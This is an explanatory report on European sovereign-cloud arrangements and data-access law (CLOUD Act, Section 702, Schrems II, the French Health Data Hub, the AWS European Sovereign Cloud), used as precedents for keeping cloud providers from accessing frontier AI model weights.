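# European sovereign clouds as precedents for keeping cloud providers outside the trust boundary of frontier model weights

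## The cloud provider and the trust boundary

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit what a foreign provider or government can do to the data and services on it. European ministries, hospitals and companies have asked for such clouds because they run much of their computing on American firms' machines. Developers of frontier AI models face a similar problem because they rent machines from the same firms and load their models' weights, the parameters learned in training, onto them.

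Cloud computing means renting computing resources on demand over a network. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) follows ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in sorting cloud services by what the customer gets. Infrastructure services supply processing, storage and virtual machines on which the customer installs an operating system. Platform services add tools for building and running applications, and application services are finished products such as office software. The more finished the product, the more of the customer's data the provider has to handle in readable form. A developer that rents machines to run its own model buys infrastructure, the type of service that requires the provider to handle the least customer data in readable form.

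Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three "hyperscalers", together hold 70 per cent of the European market for these services, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their local revenues between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their share fell from 29 per cent to 15 per cent by 2022 and has stayed there. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2 per cent each. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, cites nearly identical figures as grounds for acting. *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), a brief from the EU's Institute for Security Studies, puts the three American firms' share lower, at 65 per cent in 2024.

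### The layers of a cloud

A trust boundary encloses the people, organisations and components that must behave properly for an asset to stay safe. Anyone outside it can be hostile without causing a loss. Being inside it means that the owner loses the asset if that party turns hostile or blunders, not that the party is trustworthy. The boundary also depends on the type of harm. If a customer encrypts a file, keeps the key on its own premises and uploads the result, the provider is outside the boundary for secrecy but still inside it for availability, since it can delete the file.

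An ordinary cloud provider is inside the trust boundary at every layer of the service. The lowest layer is the building, where the provider controls entry and supplies power and network lines. A person who can touch a machine can unplug it, remove its disks or attach a probe to its memory.

The servers and their firmware come next. Firmware is the built-in code that starts a machine before any operating system loads, so whoever controls it can tamper with whatever loads afterwards. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the chipmaker's guidance for running models in hardware-protected machines, leaves the host firmware to the manufacturer or the platform operator. The same party supplies the hypervisor and decides which graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) a customer's machine receives.

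A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine among several customers and keeps them apart by managing all of their memory. The cloud provider runs the hypervisor, so it can read anything stored there unless the hardware shields the memory, a technique called confidential computing. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes one of the AI company's hosted services, accordingly calls the infrastructure provider highly privileged.

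The control plane is the layer of systems above the individual machine that creates, copies, moves and deletes a customer's machines and disks, and checks who may give such orders. Anyone who controls it can order a copy of a disk, or have a customer's next machine start on a particular server, without breaking in, and these orders look like routine traffic.

Many customers also keep their encryption keys in a service that the provider runs. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not from the provider, which holds both the encrypted data and the keys. Support work can also give the provider access, because its engineers may have to log in to systems that hold customer data when something fails. The customer usually learns of this access from logs that the provider itself keeps.

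A careful provider must keep updating its firmware, hypervisor and control software, so inspecting one version is weak evidence about later ones. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research, describes a private chat system on protected GPUs. According to the paper, to keep the provider outside the trust boundary, the customer needs either virtualisation code that is open to inspection or its own virtualisation stack and trusted operating system. The laboratory assumes that this condition holds, which suggests that it is hard to meet.

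### The provider's four powers

Four powers follow from these positions. Any sovereign cloud can be assessed by which of these powers it removes and who vouches for their removal.

- Reading is the ability to see customer data in the clear. It comes with physical access, the hypervisor, the stored keys and support logins.
- Compelled disclosure happens when a court or agency with authority over the provider orders it to hand over what it can reach. Strictly speaking this is a weakness of the provider and a power of somebody else, but the customer suffers it in the same way.
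- Alteration is the ability to change the systems that handle the data, through firmware, the hypervisor or an update.
- Interruption is the ability to stop the service, whether by cutting the power, closing the account or withholding updates until the software is no longer safe to run.

Alteration deserves the most suspicion because it can make the others possible again. A provider that cannot read a customer's data today could ship an update tomorrow that copies the keys, and a government that gets nothing useful from a disclosure order may turn its attention to updates. Interruption depends less on the others. A provider can switch off a machine without being able to read its data, so encryption does not prevent this.

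### Why weights are harder to protect than a document

A language model consists of an architecture, which is its design, and weights, which are the very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. RAND (2024), in a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts, focused on protecting the weights because they result from a developer's expensive investments in data, computing and algorithmic work. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the running cost at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

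A thief who copies a weights file gets the whole asset, without the developer's monitoring and usage limits, whereas a thief who takes a thousand files from a ministry leaves the rest secret. No one can recall the copied weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites incidents at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

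RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which is scattered over code, messages and people's heads, and which someone can pass on in a short conversation. Weights are a single, large digital object, which makes them somewhat easier to defend. RAND's earlier study put frontier models in the terabytes. One terabyte takes about three months to leave a building at a million bits per second, and a little over two hours at a billion. RAND therefore includes hardware limits on the rate of output among its measures for the fourth of its five security levels. These limits are more useful when the owner of the weights controls the ways data can leave the building. In a rented data centre, the provider runs the network, and its technicians can get to the machines without using it.

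The greatest difficulty is that a popular model's weights are always in use, and encryption on disk protects them only when they are not. An archive can stay encrypted for years because nobody has to compute on it, but a model needs its weights in readable form inside the processor for every word it produces. RAND notes that commercial models must be online almost constantly, which limits how far their owners can isolate them.

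How far this puts the provider inside the trust boundary was openly disputed in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. He inferred from the regions in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Anthropic's Claude models that copies of the weights sat in many of their ordinary data centres, where he thought Anthropic probably had no cameras and no access logs it could verify. He argued that a provider's own espionage team could therefore reach the machines with an order from a senior executive, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.

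Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else, and declined to discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, answered that the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 update to the policy had excluded "sophisticated insiders". On this reading, people at a provider who have access to the weights count as insiders. Habryka thought this reading was strained, and estimated that it enlarged the excluded group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access. The two were closer on the danger itself than their argument suggests. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a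 year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft even had a team for such work near zero, given the prison sentences and commercial ruin that would follow.

Anthropic has since overhauled the policy, in what Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls its most significant update yet, so the dispute over the old wording is now mostly of historical interest. But it is still true that if a security standard does not account for threats from a provider's staff because they are insiders, the safety of the weights depends on those staff behaving well, which is what it means for them to be inside the trust boundary. OpenAI had already said in October 2023, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it shared its unreleased weights with nobody outside the company except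 its partner Microsoft.

### What Europe fears and what a weights owner fears

European customers are a useful precedent because they have obtained concessions from these same companies. They could not easily do without the hyperscalers' technology, but they could press for different terms, and the hyperscalers responded by building separate regional offers. Bômont judges that these offers formally comply with European specifications and give genuine technical protection, though they cannot fully remove the risk of outside interference. A leading AI developer is in a similar bargaining position, because it depends on a handful of suppliers but is too large a customer for them to ignore.

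The two kinds of customer want different things, however. The European Commission sees two dangers in depending on "third-country" (non-EU) providers: foreign laws that force a provider to hand over data, and decisions taken abroad that disrupt a service. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Propp (2026) links the first to the CLOUD Act, an American law that covers data American providers hold abroad, and the second to American sanctions, the so-called kill switch. On the yardstick above, Europe is chiefly worried about compelled disclosure and interruption, both of which usually begin with a legal instrument served on a company.

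The owner of model weights worries mainly about theft. RAND's security levels rise with the strength of the attacker, from amateurs, through criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, including bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired. None of these three requires a court order, so being beyond the reach of American courts does not make a provider any safer from them.

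The concerns overlap at one point. RAND warns that organisations will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. In those countries, it matters to a weights owner too which state has power over the building and its staff. But the concerns can conflict over interruptions to service. A hospital wants its service to survive a dispute between governments, which is a reason to have spare copies and spare operators. For a model's owner, every spare copy of the weights is one more thing to steal, and the owner might well prefer a suspect machine to shut down.

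European arrangements for limiting the cloud provider come in three main kinds. Under a residency promise, the provider commits to storing and processing data only in a stated territory, but otherwise runs the service much as before. Under local operation, staff, companies and control systems in the customer's jurisdiction run the cloud, whoever owns it, as in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. Under local ownership, a European company owns and runs the cloud using software licensed from a hyperscaler, as S3NS does in France with Google's software.

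## Schrems II, the CLOUD Act and compelled access to data

A residency promise fixes where a customer's data is stored, but courts serve orders on companies, and a company can often fetch a file from another continent in seconds. US law has two main ways to make a cloud company do this. Prosecutors investigating a crime use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress amended in 2018 through the CLOUD Act. Intelligence agencies use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires neither a crime nor a judge's approval of each target. A summary by the French Senate adds Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs what the agencies collect by their own means, such as tapping cables abroad, and gives them no power to compel a company.

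### From Dublin to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drugs investigation. Microsoft stored the messages in Dublin. It handed over the account records kept in the United States but refused to produce the messages, arguing that an American warrant has no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages without leaving the United States, so the search would not take place abroad. The trial court agreed with the government, but a federal appeals court reversed its decision in July 2016. The appeals judges reasoned that Congress had not intended warrants under the 1986 Stored Communications Act to apply outside the country, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the messages.

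The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018 but never decided it. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, the government obtained a new warrant under it, and the court dismissed the case as moot.

Under the Act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States. The phrase comes from ordinary litigation, where American courts apply it to documents that a party has a legal right to obtain, and some courts extend it to documents that the party could obtain in practice. On either reading, a parent company that can instruct its Irish subsidiary to produce a file probably controls the file. On the wider reading, a company whose engineers can log in and copy the file probably controls it too. A European provider has the same duty if it does enough business in the United States to fall under an American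 court's jurisdiction. An American firm that has only licensed software to an independent European operator is much less able to obtain data, and sovereign clouds under local ownership rely on that difference.

A provider can control a file without being able to read it. According to the US Justice Department's 2019 white paper, the CLOUD Act is neutral on encryption, meaning it creates no new duty to decrypt. A provider that holds an encrypted file without the key can hand over only the encrypted file. Amazon relies on this point. In a sworn hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Arnaud David of AWS told French deputies that a legal order can produce only data to which a provider has technical access.

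A provider can contest an order on several grounds. Prosecutors in practice need a warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files, which requires a judge to find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. The provider can argue that the warrant is defective or too broad. The CLOUD Act also allows a provider to contest an order by filing a motion within 14 days. The provider must show that it reasonably believes the customer is neither American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. The judge then weighs, among other things, the two countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad and the importance of the data to the investigation.

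For countries without an agreement, the provider must rely on comity, the older judge-made practice of weighing a foreign state's interests, and the result is hard to predict. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows recognition of a foreign order for personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A provider could therefore be punished for contempt in the United States if it refuses an American order, or fined in Europe if it complies. Its customer may not know about the order, because an American court can forbid the provider to disclose it.

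Defenders of the Act think that Europeans exaggerate what it allows. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the deputies at the same hearing that it permits no automatic or mass access, and that Microsoft routinely challenges requests. She also pointed to the EU's own e-evidence regulation of 2023, under which an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is. This is a fair point, and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which most European states have joined, uses nearly the same test of possession or control. So Europe objects less to the reach of such orders than to having no say in them.

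This route poses a narrow danger to model weights. Prosecutors would rarely have reason to think a weights file contained evidence of a crime, though they might in a case about stolen trade secrets. An American developer would gain little by renting from a provider outside American jurisdiction, since the government could serve the developer itself. A European developer that rents from an American provider, however, creates a route to its weights that would not otherwise exist. Even then, under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should approach a business customer directly, where practical, before turning to its cloud provider.

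### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 has a different purpose, foreign intelligence, and a different kind of judicial control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up a certification with procedures for choosing targets and handling the collected data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified, reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct communications providers to help it collect the communications of non-Americans whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. No judge reviews the individual targets. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), there are hundreds of thousands of targets each year, and the government says that more than 60 per cent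 of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702.

The provision expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it has continued. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the court renewed its approval in March 2026, and a transitional rule keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027.

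Some commentators have suggested that providers might refuse to cooperate in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service offers little support for that idea. Providers' protection from lawsuits also continues, and the court can still hold a company that disobeys in contempt. In 2008, the court enforced a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law that had already expired.

Unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target after March, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports an attempt to revive section 702 through the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want a warrant requirement first. The proposed warrant would apply when officials search the collected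 material for Americans, so it would not protect Europeans whose messages the agencies had collected. Two Republican committee chairs have also urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

Section 702's limits on targets also matter for model weights. The agencies may not use it to target an American company, regardless of what the company stores or where, but a developer in Paris has no such protection.

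### Why Privacy Shield fell and the standard clauses survived

Section 702 was central to the EU Court of Justice's July 2020 judgment in case C-311/18, known as Schrems II after Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner whose complaint led to it. Schrems had objected to Facebook's Irish company sending his data to its American parent, where US intelligence agencies could access it. The GDPR restricts such transfers. One lawful basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a third country protects personal data well enough. Another is a set of standard contractual clauses, a Commission template that the exporter and the recipient both sign. The Court had already struck down one adequacy decision for the United States, Safe Harbor, in 2015. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes the fall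 of both Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, to American surveillance that did not meet European standards of privacy and redress.

The Court first considered whether EU law applied, because national security lies largely outside it. It held that the GDPR covers a commercial transfer between two companies even if a foreign intelligence agency may later read the data. It also held that exported data must have protection "essentially equivalent" to what it has in the EU, whether the transfer relies on the standard clauses or an adequacy decision.

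Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a state may interfere with privacy only as far as strictly necessary, and the law that permits the interference must itself set out its limits. The Court found no such limits for non-Americans in section 702, since the surveillance court reviewed the programmes as a whole and not the choice of each target. A 2014 presidential directive placed some limits on the agencies but gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. Executive Order 12333 allowed the agencies, without judicial oversight, to take data from undersea cables as it travelled to the United States.

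The Charter also guarantees a hearing before an independent tribunal. Privacy Shield let people complain to an Ombudsperson in the State Department. The Court noted that this official answered to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal and could not make decisions binding on the intelligence services. The Court annulled the adequacy decision on both surveillance and redress grounds and allowed no grace period.

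The Court upheld the standard clauses because they are a contract between the exporter and the recipient and do not depend on a finding about any country's law. Privacy Shield depended on a finding that the United States protected data adequately, which was wrong. The clauses cannot bind a foreign government, but the Court considered them valid so long as they contained workable means of stopping a transfer when the recipient could not keep its promises. It found such means in the template. The recipient must tell the exporter if local law prevents it from complying, and the exporter must then suspend the transfer or end the contract.

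This moved a lot of work onto exporters. A European company that uses the clauses must check, with the recipient's help, whether the destination's law and practice would make them ineffective. If so, it must add "supplementary measures" to raise protection to the European level. If no measure is good enough, it must stop exporting the data, and if it doesn't, the data protection authority must order it to stop.

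### Data that a provider needs in the clear

The judgment did not specify which measures would be sufficient. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed this in its Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021. They set out six steps for an exporter: mapping its transfers, identifying the legal basis for each, assessing the foreign law and how the authorities apply it, selecting supplementary measures, completing any formalities, and repeating the assessment at intervals. The Board expected contracts and internal policies to be insufficient by themselves where the foreign law was the problem, because neither binds a foreign state. That leaves technical measures, which the Board tested on seven worked examples.

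Encrypted backup is one example that passes. The exporter encrypts the data before sending it, using a method strong enough to resist the foreign state's codebreakers for as long as the data must stay secret. The exporter keeps the keys itself or leaves them with a trusted body in Europe or in a country with an adequacy decision. The provider cannot read the data it stores, so an order served on the provider yields nothing useful. Split processing also passes. In this case, the exporter divides the data among providers in different jurisdictions so that no single provider can reconstruct it.

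In use case 6, an exporter sends data to a cloud provider that needs it in the clear to do its work, in a country whose authorities can demand access beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Board could think of no technical measure, given the state of the art, that would prevent this access from infringing people's fundamental rights. Encrypting the data both in transit and at rest does not help if the provider holds the keys.

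The owner of a hosted model is in much the same position. Encrypted weights in storage resemble the encrypted backup that the Board accepts, but running the model requires the weights in readable form on the provider's machine. The Board's conclusion did not depend on the type of data, so its technical reasoning also applies to weights, even though its legal reasoning may not.

But use case 6 is an imperfect fit for model weights. The provider in that case has to read the data to perform its service, as a payroll company does. A provider that only rents out machines does not need to, although its control of the machines could let it see the weights. The Board did not rule out later technology that would let a provider process data without access to it in the clear, and confidential computing is an attempt to do this.

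### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. To make this possible, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022, which limits American intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, which can hear Europeans' complaints and issue binding decisions but is part of the executive branch rather than the judiciary. A company that sends personal data to an American firm certified under the framework needs no supplementary measures. More than 3,700 organisations took part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

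Philippe Latombe, a French deputy, challenged the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework decision. He also sits on the board of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, but brought the case in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It held that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges gave enough assurance of their independence, even though those rules came from the executive and not from Congress. Its other main conclusion was that bulk collection of data needs no prior approval if a court can review it afterwards (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*).

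Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice of appeal, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. Two concern whether the review court's judges are independent and whether an executive text can establish such a tribunal "by law". A third disputes the General Court's reading of Schrems II on advance approval of bulk collection. The fourth concerns the president's power to secretly update the list of purposes for such collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Duball reported on the case.

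The General Court judged the decision on the facts and law of July 2023, so its judgment does not cover later changes in US law. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss without cause a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the arrangement had collapsed, because EU law requires independent oversight and the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission for a review in July, and Schrems is preparing a new complaint.

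Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, answered that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access. She is right about the trade commission. But noyb points out that the review court's independence rests on an executive order that the president can change at any time, and after *Slaughter* it is harder to see what would stop him. Even before that judgment, Nash (2025) called the framework politically fragile in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*. The final expiry of section 702 would help the framework by removing one of the statutes that led the Court of Justice to strike down Privacy Shield, but Executive Order 12333 would remain.

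The framework makes data exports lawful but doesn't change what a provider can technically read. If the Court of Justice annuls it, the data will still be on the same machines, and customers will have to return to the Board's list of measures.

### What the companies have sworn to

The best public evidence on how often American authorities obtain European customers' data, as opposed to whether they legally may, comes from French parliamentary hearings. On 10 June 2025 a Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its public-sector technical director (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). When the senators asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' explicit agreement, he said he could not. According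 to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body that serves schools and town halls.

Carniaux also qualified that answer, though many accounts leave this out. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he said no European company had been affected and that Microsoft kept the data within the EU. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that he said the company does hand over data when the law compels it. The testimony is therefore an admission about legal duty, and its only evidence of how often such disclosures happen is that Microsoft's representative knew of no case.

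Latombe returned to the subject in May 2026 as chair of a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, and put all three hyperscalers under oath. Latombe opened by asking what an oath was worth to them, saying that Microsoft had dismissed Carniaux days after the Senate hearing. De Bilbao replied that Carniaux's departure had nothing to do with it. The Assemblée nationale's record shows three different kinds of answer about disclosures:

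| Company | What its representatives said under oath |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | It has never disclosed data of a French public-sector customer to a foreign authority, and has never passed on data from European public administrations |
| AWS | No request has led to disclosure to the American government of data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States |
| Google | American law forbids it to give details of FISA requests; its transparency report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise |

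Microsoft's assurance covers public bodies but not private companies. The AWS statement is the broadest, and David said it included requests that came with a demand for secrecy. That is hard to reconcile with Google's account of the same law, under which a company may publish only a range that begins at zero. Latombe remarked on the inconsistency. No outsider can check any of the three statements, and local executives may not know what requests their parent company has received. If the statements are true, disclosure of European institutional data is very rare or has not happened. A customer deciding where to put an ordinary database can reasonably give that record some weight, but it is less reassuring for an asset whose owner could not recover from a single disclosure.

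### Weights as personal and non-personal data

Schrems II protects people's personal data. A weights file is a list of numbers, and whether it counts as personal data depends on what someone can extract from it. Models can memorise parts of their training text, and a determined user can sometimes recover names, addresses or whole passages. However, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because its parameters hold fragments of language rather than records about anyone.

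The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It held that authorities cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining training subjects' personal data is insignificant, both by extracting it directly from the model and through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use. A developer needs documents to show that its model is anonymous, such as records of how it filtered the training data and how well the model resisted extraction attacks.

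Some frontier weights may well fail these tests, but that would give their owners little protection. The export rules would restrict the developer and its provider for the benefit of the people whose data was used in training, who could complain to a regulator if the weights went abroad unlawfully. The GDPR does not protect the model's abilities, which are what a thief wants. The rules would also apply to exports from the EU, whereas the leading American developers train their models in the United States.

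Weights that are not personal data fall under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the Union where that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Otherwise the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for instance by showing a clear link to a suspect. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objection and take account of the interests that EU law protects. The provider can ask a national authority whether these conditions are met, notably where trade secrets are at stake. It must disclose no more than the minimum and must tell the customer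 beforehand, except where law enforcement requires secrecy.

For a developer with weights in a European data centre, the Article is more useful than the GDPR because the interests it recognises include trade secrets. An ordinary American warrant might still satisfy all its conditions, because such a warrant is specific and open to challenge. A directive under section 702 fits them much less well. The Article regulates only how a provider responds to a foreign government, so it offers no remedy against an employee who copies the weights for money.

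### The French Health Data Hub

French judges and regulators had to apply these ideas when the government put the nation's health records on Microsoft's cloud. The Health Data Hub, a public body that gathers medical and insurance data for research, compared possible hosts in November 2019. According to the Health Data Hub (2024), its criteria included a mature service, coverage of its technical needs and France's certification for hosting health data. The government chose Microsoft's Azure without a competitive tender.

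Soon after Schrems II, opponents of the Health Data Hub went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Unlike the data in Schrems's case, the Hub's data was meant to stay in Europe. Microsoft had agreed to process it there, and a ministerial order of 9 October 2020 forbade transfers outside the EU. The CNIL still told the court that the data should move, after a transition period, to a host outside the reach of American law. In an urgent ruling on 13 October, the judge accepted that American authorities might demand data from Microsoft and that the company might be unable to refuse. But the judge declined to suspend the project, reasoning that the EU Court had ruled only on exports, that the danger was hypothetical, that the Hub had replaced patients' names with codes, and that researchers needed the platform during the Covid-19 epidemic. The judge told the Hub to keep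 strengthening its safeguards with Microsoft.

The government had by then promised to move the Hub to a French or European host. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, told senators on 8 October 2020 that it was working on the move, according to the written question *Appel d'offres pour nouvel hébergeur du HDH* (Latombe, 2023). Another question to the Assemblée nationale quotes the Hub's director, Stéphanie Combes, as saying that a move did not seem feasible before 2025.

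In December 2023 the CNIL gave the Hub permission for three years to build a further database on Azure for a project with the European Medicines Agency. It regretted that no provider free of foreign law could meet the Hub's needs. The Conseil d'État declined to suspend the permission in March 2024. The regulator and the court thus accepted the risk from foreign law for limited sets of coded data while there was no substitute. But the CNIL refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full main national database because of the reach of American law, according to Marchandon.

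On 23 April 2026 the Hub chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, to replace Microsoft. Scaleway (2026) announced that it would host a copy of the main national database, the step that had been blocked under Microsoft. The Hub expects the new platform to open between late 2026 and early 2027. It judged the candidates on more than 350 technical criteria. Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub* notes that Scaleway was still working towards SecNumCloud, the French state's security qualification for clouds, when it won. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* infers that the technical criteria outweighed rivals' existing qualifications.

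The move takes the records out of an American company's control, but it does not by itself put the host outside the trust boundary, because Scaleway's administrators will run the machines as Microsoft's did, and French courts can give them orders. A speaker at an earlier hearing of Latombe's inquiry cited the choice of Scaleway as proof that alternatives exist (Assemblée nationale, 2026). The inquiry's final report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), appeared in July and, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, called the years with Microsoft a failure on every count.

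## Local operation under American ownership in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud

The Health Data Hub dealt with the reach of American law by choosing a French host. Amazon offers European customers local operation instead. They keep an American provider, but only people in Europe run the machines.

Data residency determines where data is stored. Local operation also limits who can log in to the machines and change their settings, and local ownership determines who can appoint, instruct and dismiss those people. AWS's ordinary European regions provide only residency. A customer can keep its files in Frankfurt, but *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (Mogull, 2026) reports that AWS's ordinary regions all rely on a control plane in the United States, and that some services, including the one that checks who may log in, exist only there.

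AWS's definition of sovereignty does not include ownership. Mustafa Isik, AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, explains the company's definition in a sponsored article, Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). He divides sovereignty into data sovereignty, meaning where data resides and which operators can access it, and operational sovereignty, meaning resilience, independence and transparency. A cloud wholly owned by an American company could meet both definitions, and most criticism of AWS's offer concerns the omission of ownership.

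### The separate cloud in Brandenburg

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the cloud within Germany, and has announced smaller extensions in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal (Amazon, 2026). The cloud is a "partition", AWS's term for a complete copy of its software and management systems on separate machines. AWS runs other partitions for the American government, the American intelligence agencies and China.

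Existing AWS customers have to open a new account to use the sovereign cloud, because accounts do not work across partitions. The sovereign cloud has its own systems for identity, billing and metering. Its domain-name servers, which direct traffic to the right machines, are named only under European top-level domains. It also has its own root certificates. Computers use certificates to confirm each other's identity before they connect, so a cloud that relied on a foreign certificate authority could lose connections if that authority withdrew its certificates.

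AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, a German limited company ultimately owned by Amazon.com, has three subsidiaries that are also GmbHs. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one employs the operating staff, another owns and runs the infrastructure, and the third holds the certificates. Customers in the EU instead sign their contracts with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, the Luxembourg company that also sells AWS's ordinary cloud in Europe, so if AWS breaks a promise, the customer's claim is against a company that does not run the infrastructure.

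The parent's two managing directors are EU citizens who live in the EU, and AWS says they must act in the parent's interests. Both also have jobs in the wider company. Stéphane Israël, who runs the sovereign cloud's operations, leads AWS's digital sovereignty work worldwide, and Stefan Hoechbauer heads AWS sales in Germany and central Europe.

In June 2025 Amazon announced an advisory board of four, with at least one independent member. AWS now lists five members, all EU citizens and residents. Three of them, Stéphane Ducable, Ian McGarry and Barbara Scarafia, work for Amazon, so its employees have a majority. The two independent members are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held a senior NATO command, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive.

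The contract gives the independent board members one narrow power. AWS must give customers twelve months' notice before a material change to the parent's articles of association (its governing rules), unless the law requires the change or the board unanimously agrees that it harms neither the cloud's independence nor AWS's obligations to customers. If the law doesn't require the change, a single independent member can therefore force AWS to give notice by withholding agreement, but can't use this clause to stop the change.

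AWS says that only EU residents working in the EU operate the cloud, and that it is gradually moving to a workforce of EU citizens so that operators have "enduring ties" to the Union. Citizenship has some legal weight because an American court can subpoena an American citizen who lives abroad. However, the contract does not require EU citizenship. The European Sovereign Cloud Addendum (AWS, 2025) defines the staff as EU residents or EU citizens who work for an AWS company registered in the EU and are in the EU while doing the job, so an American living in Berlin can qualify.

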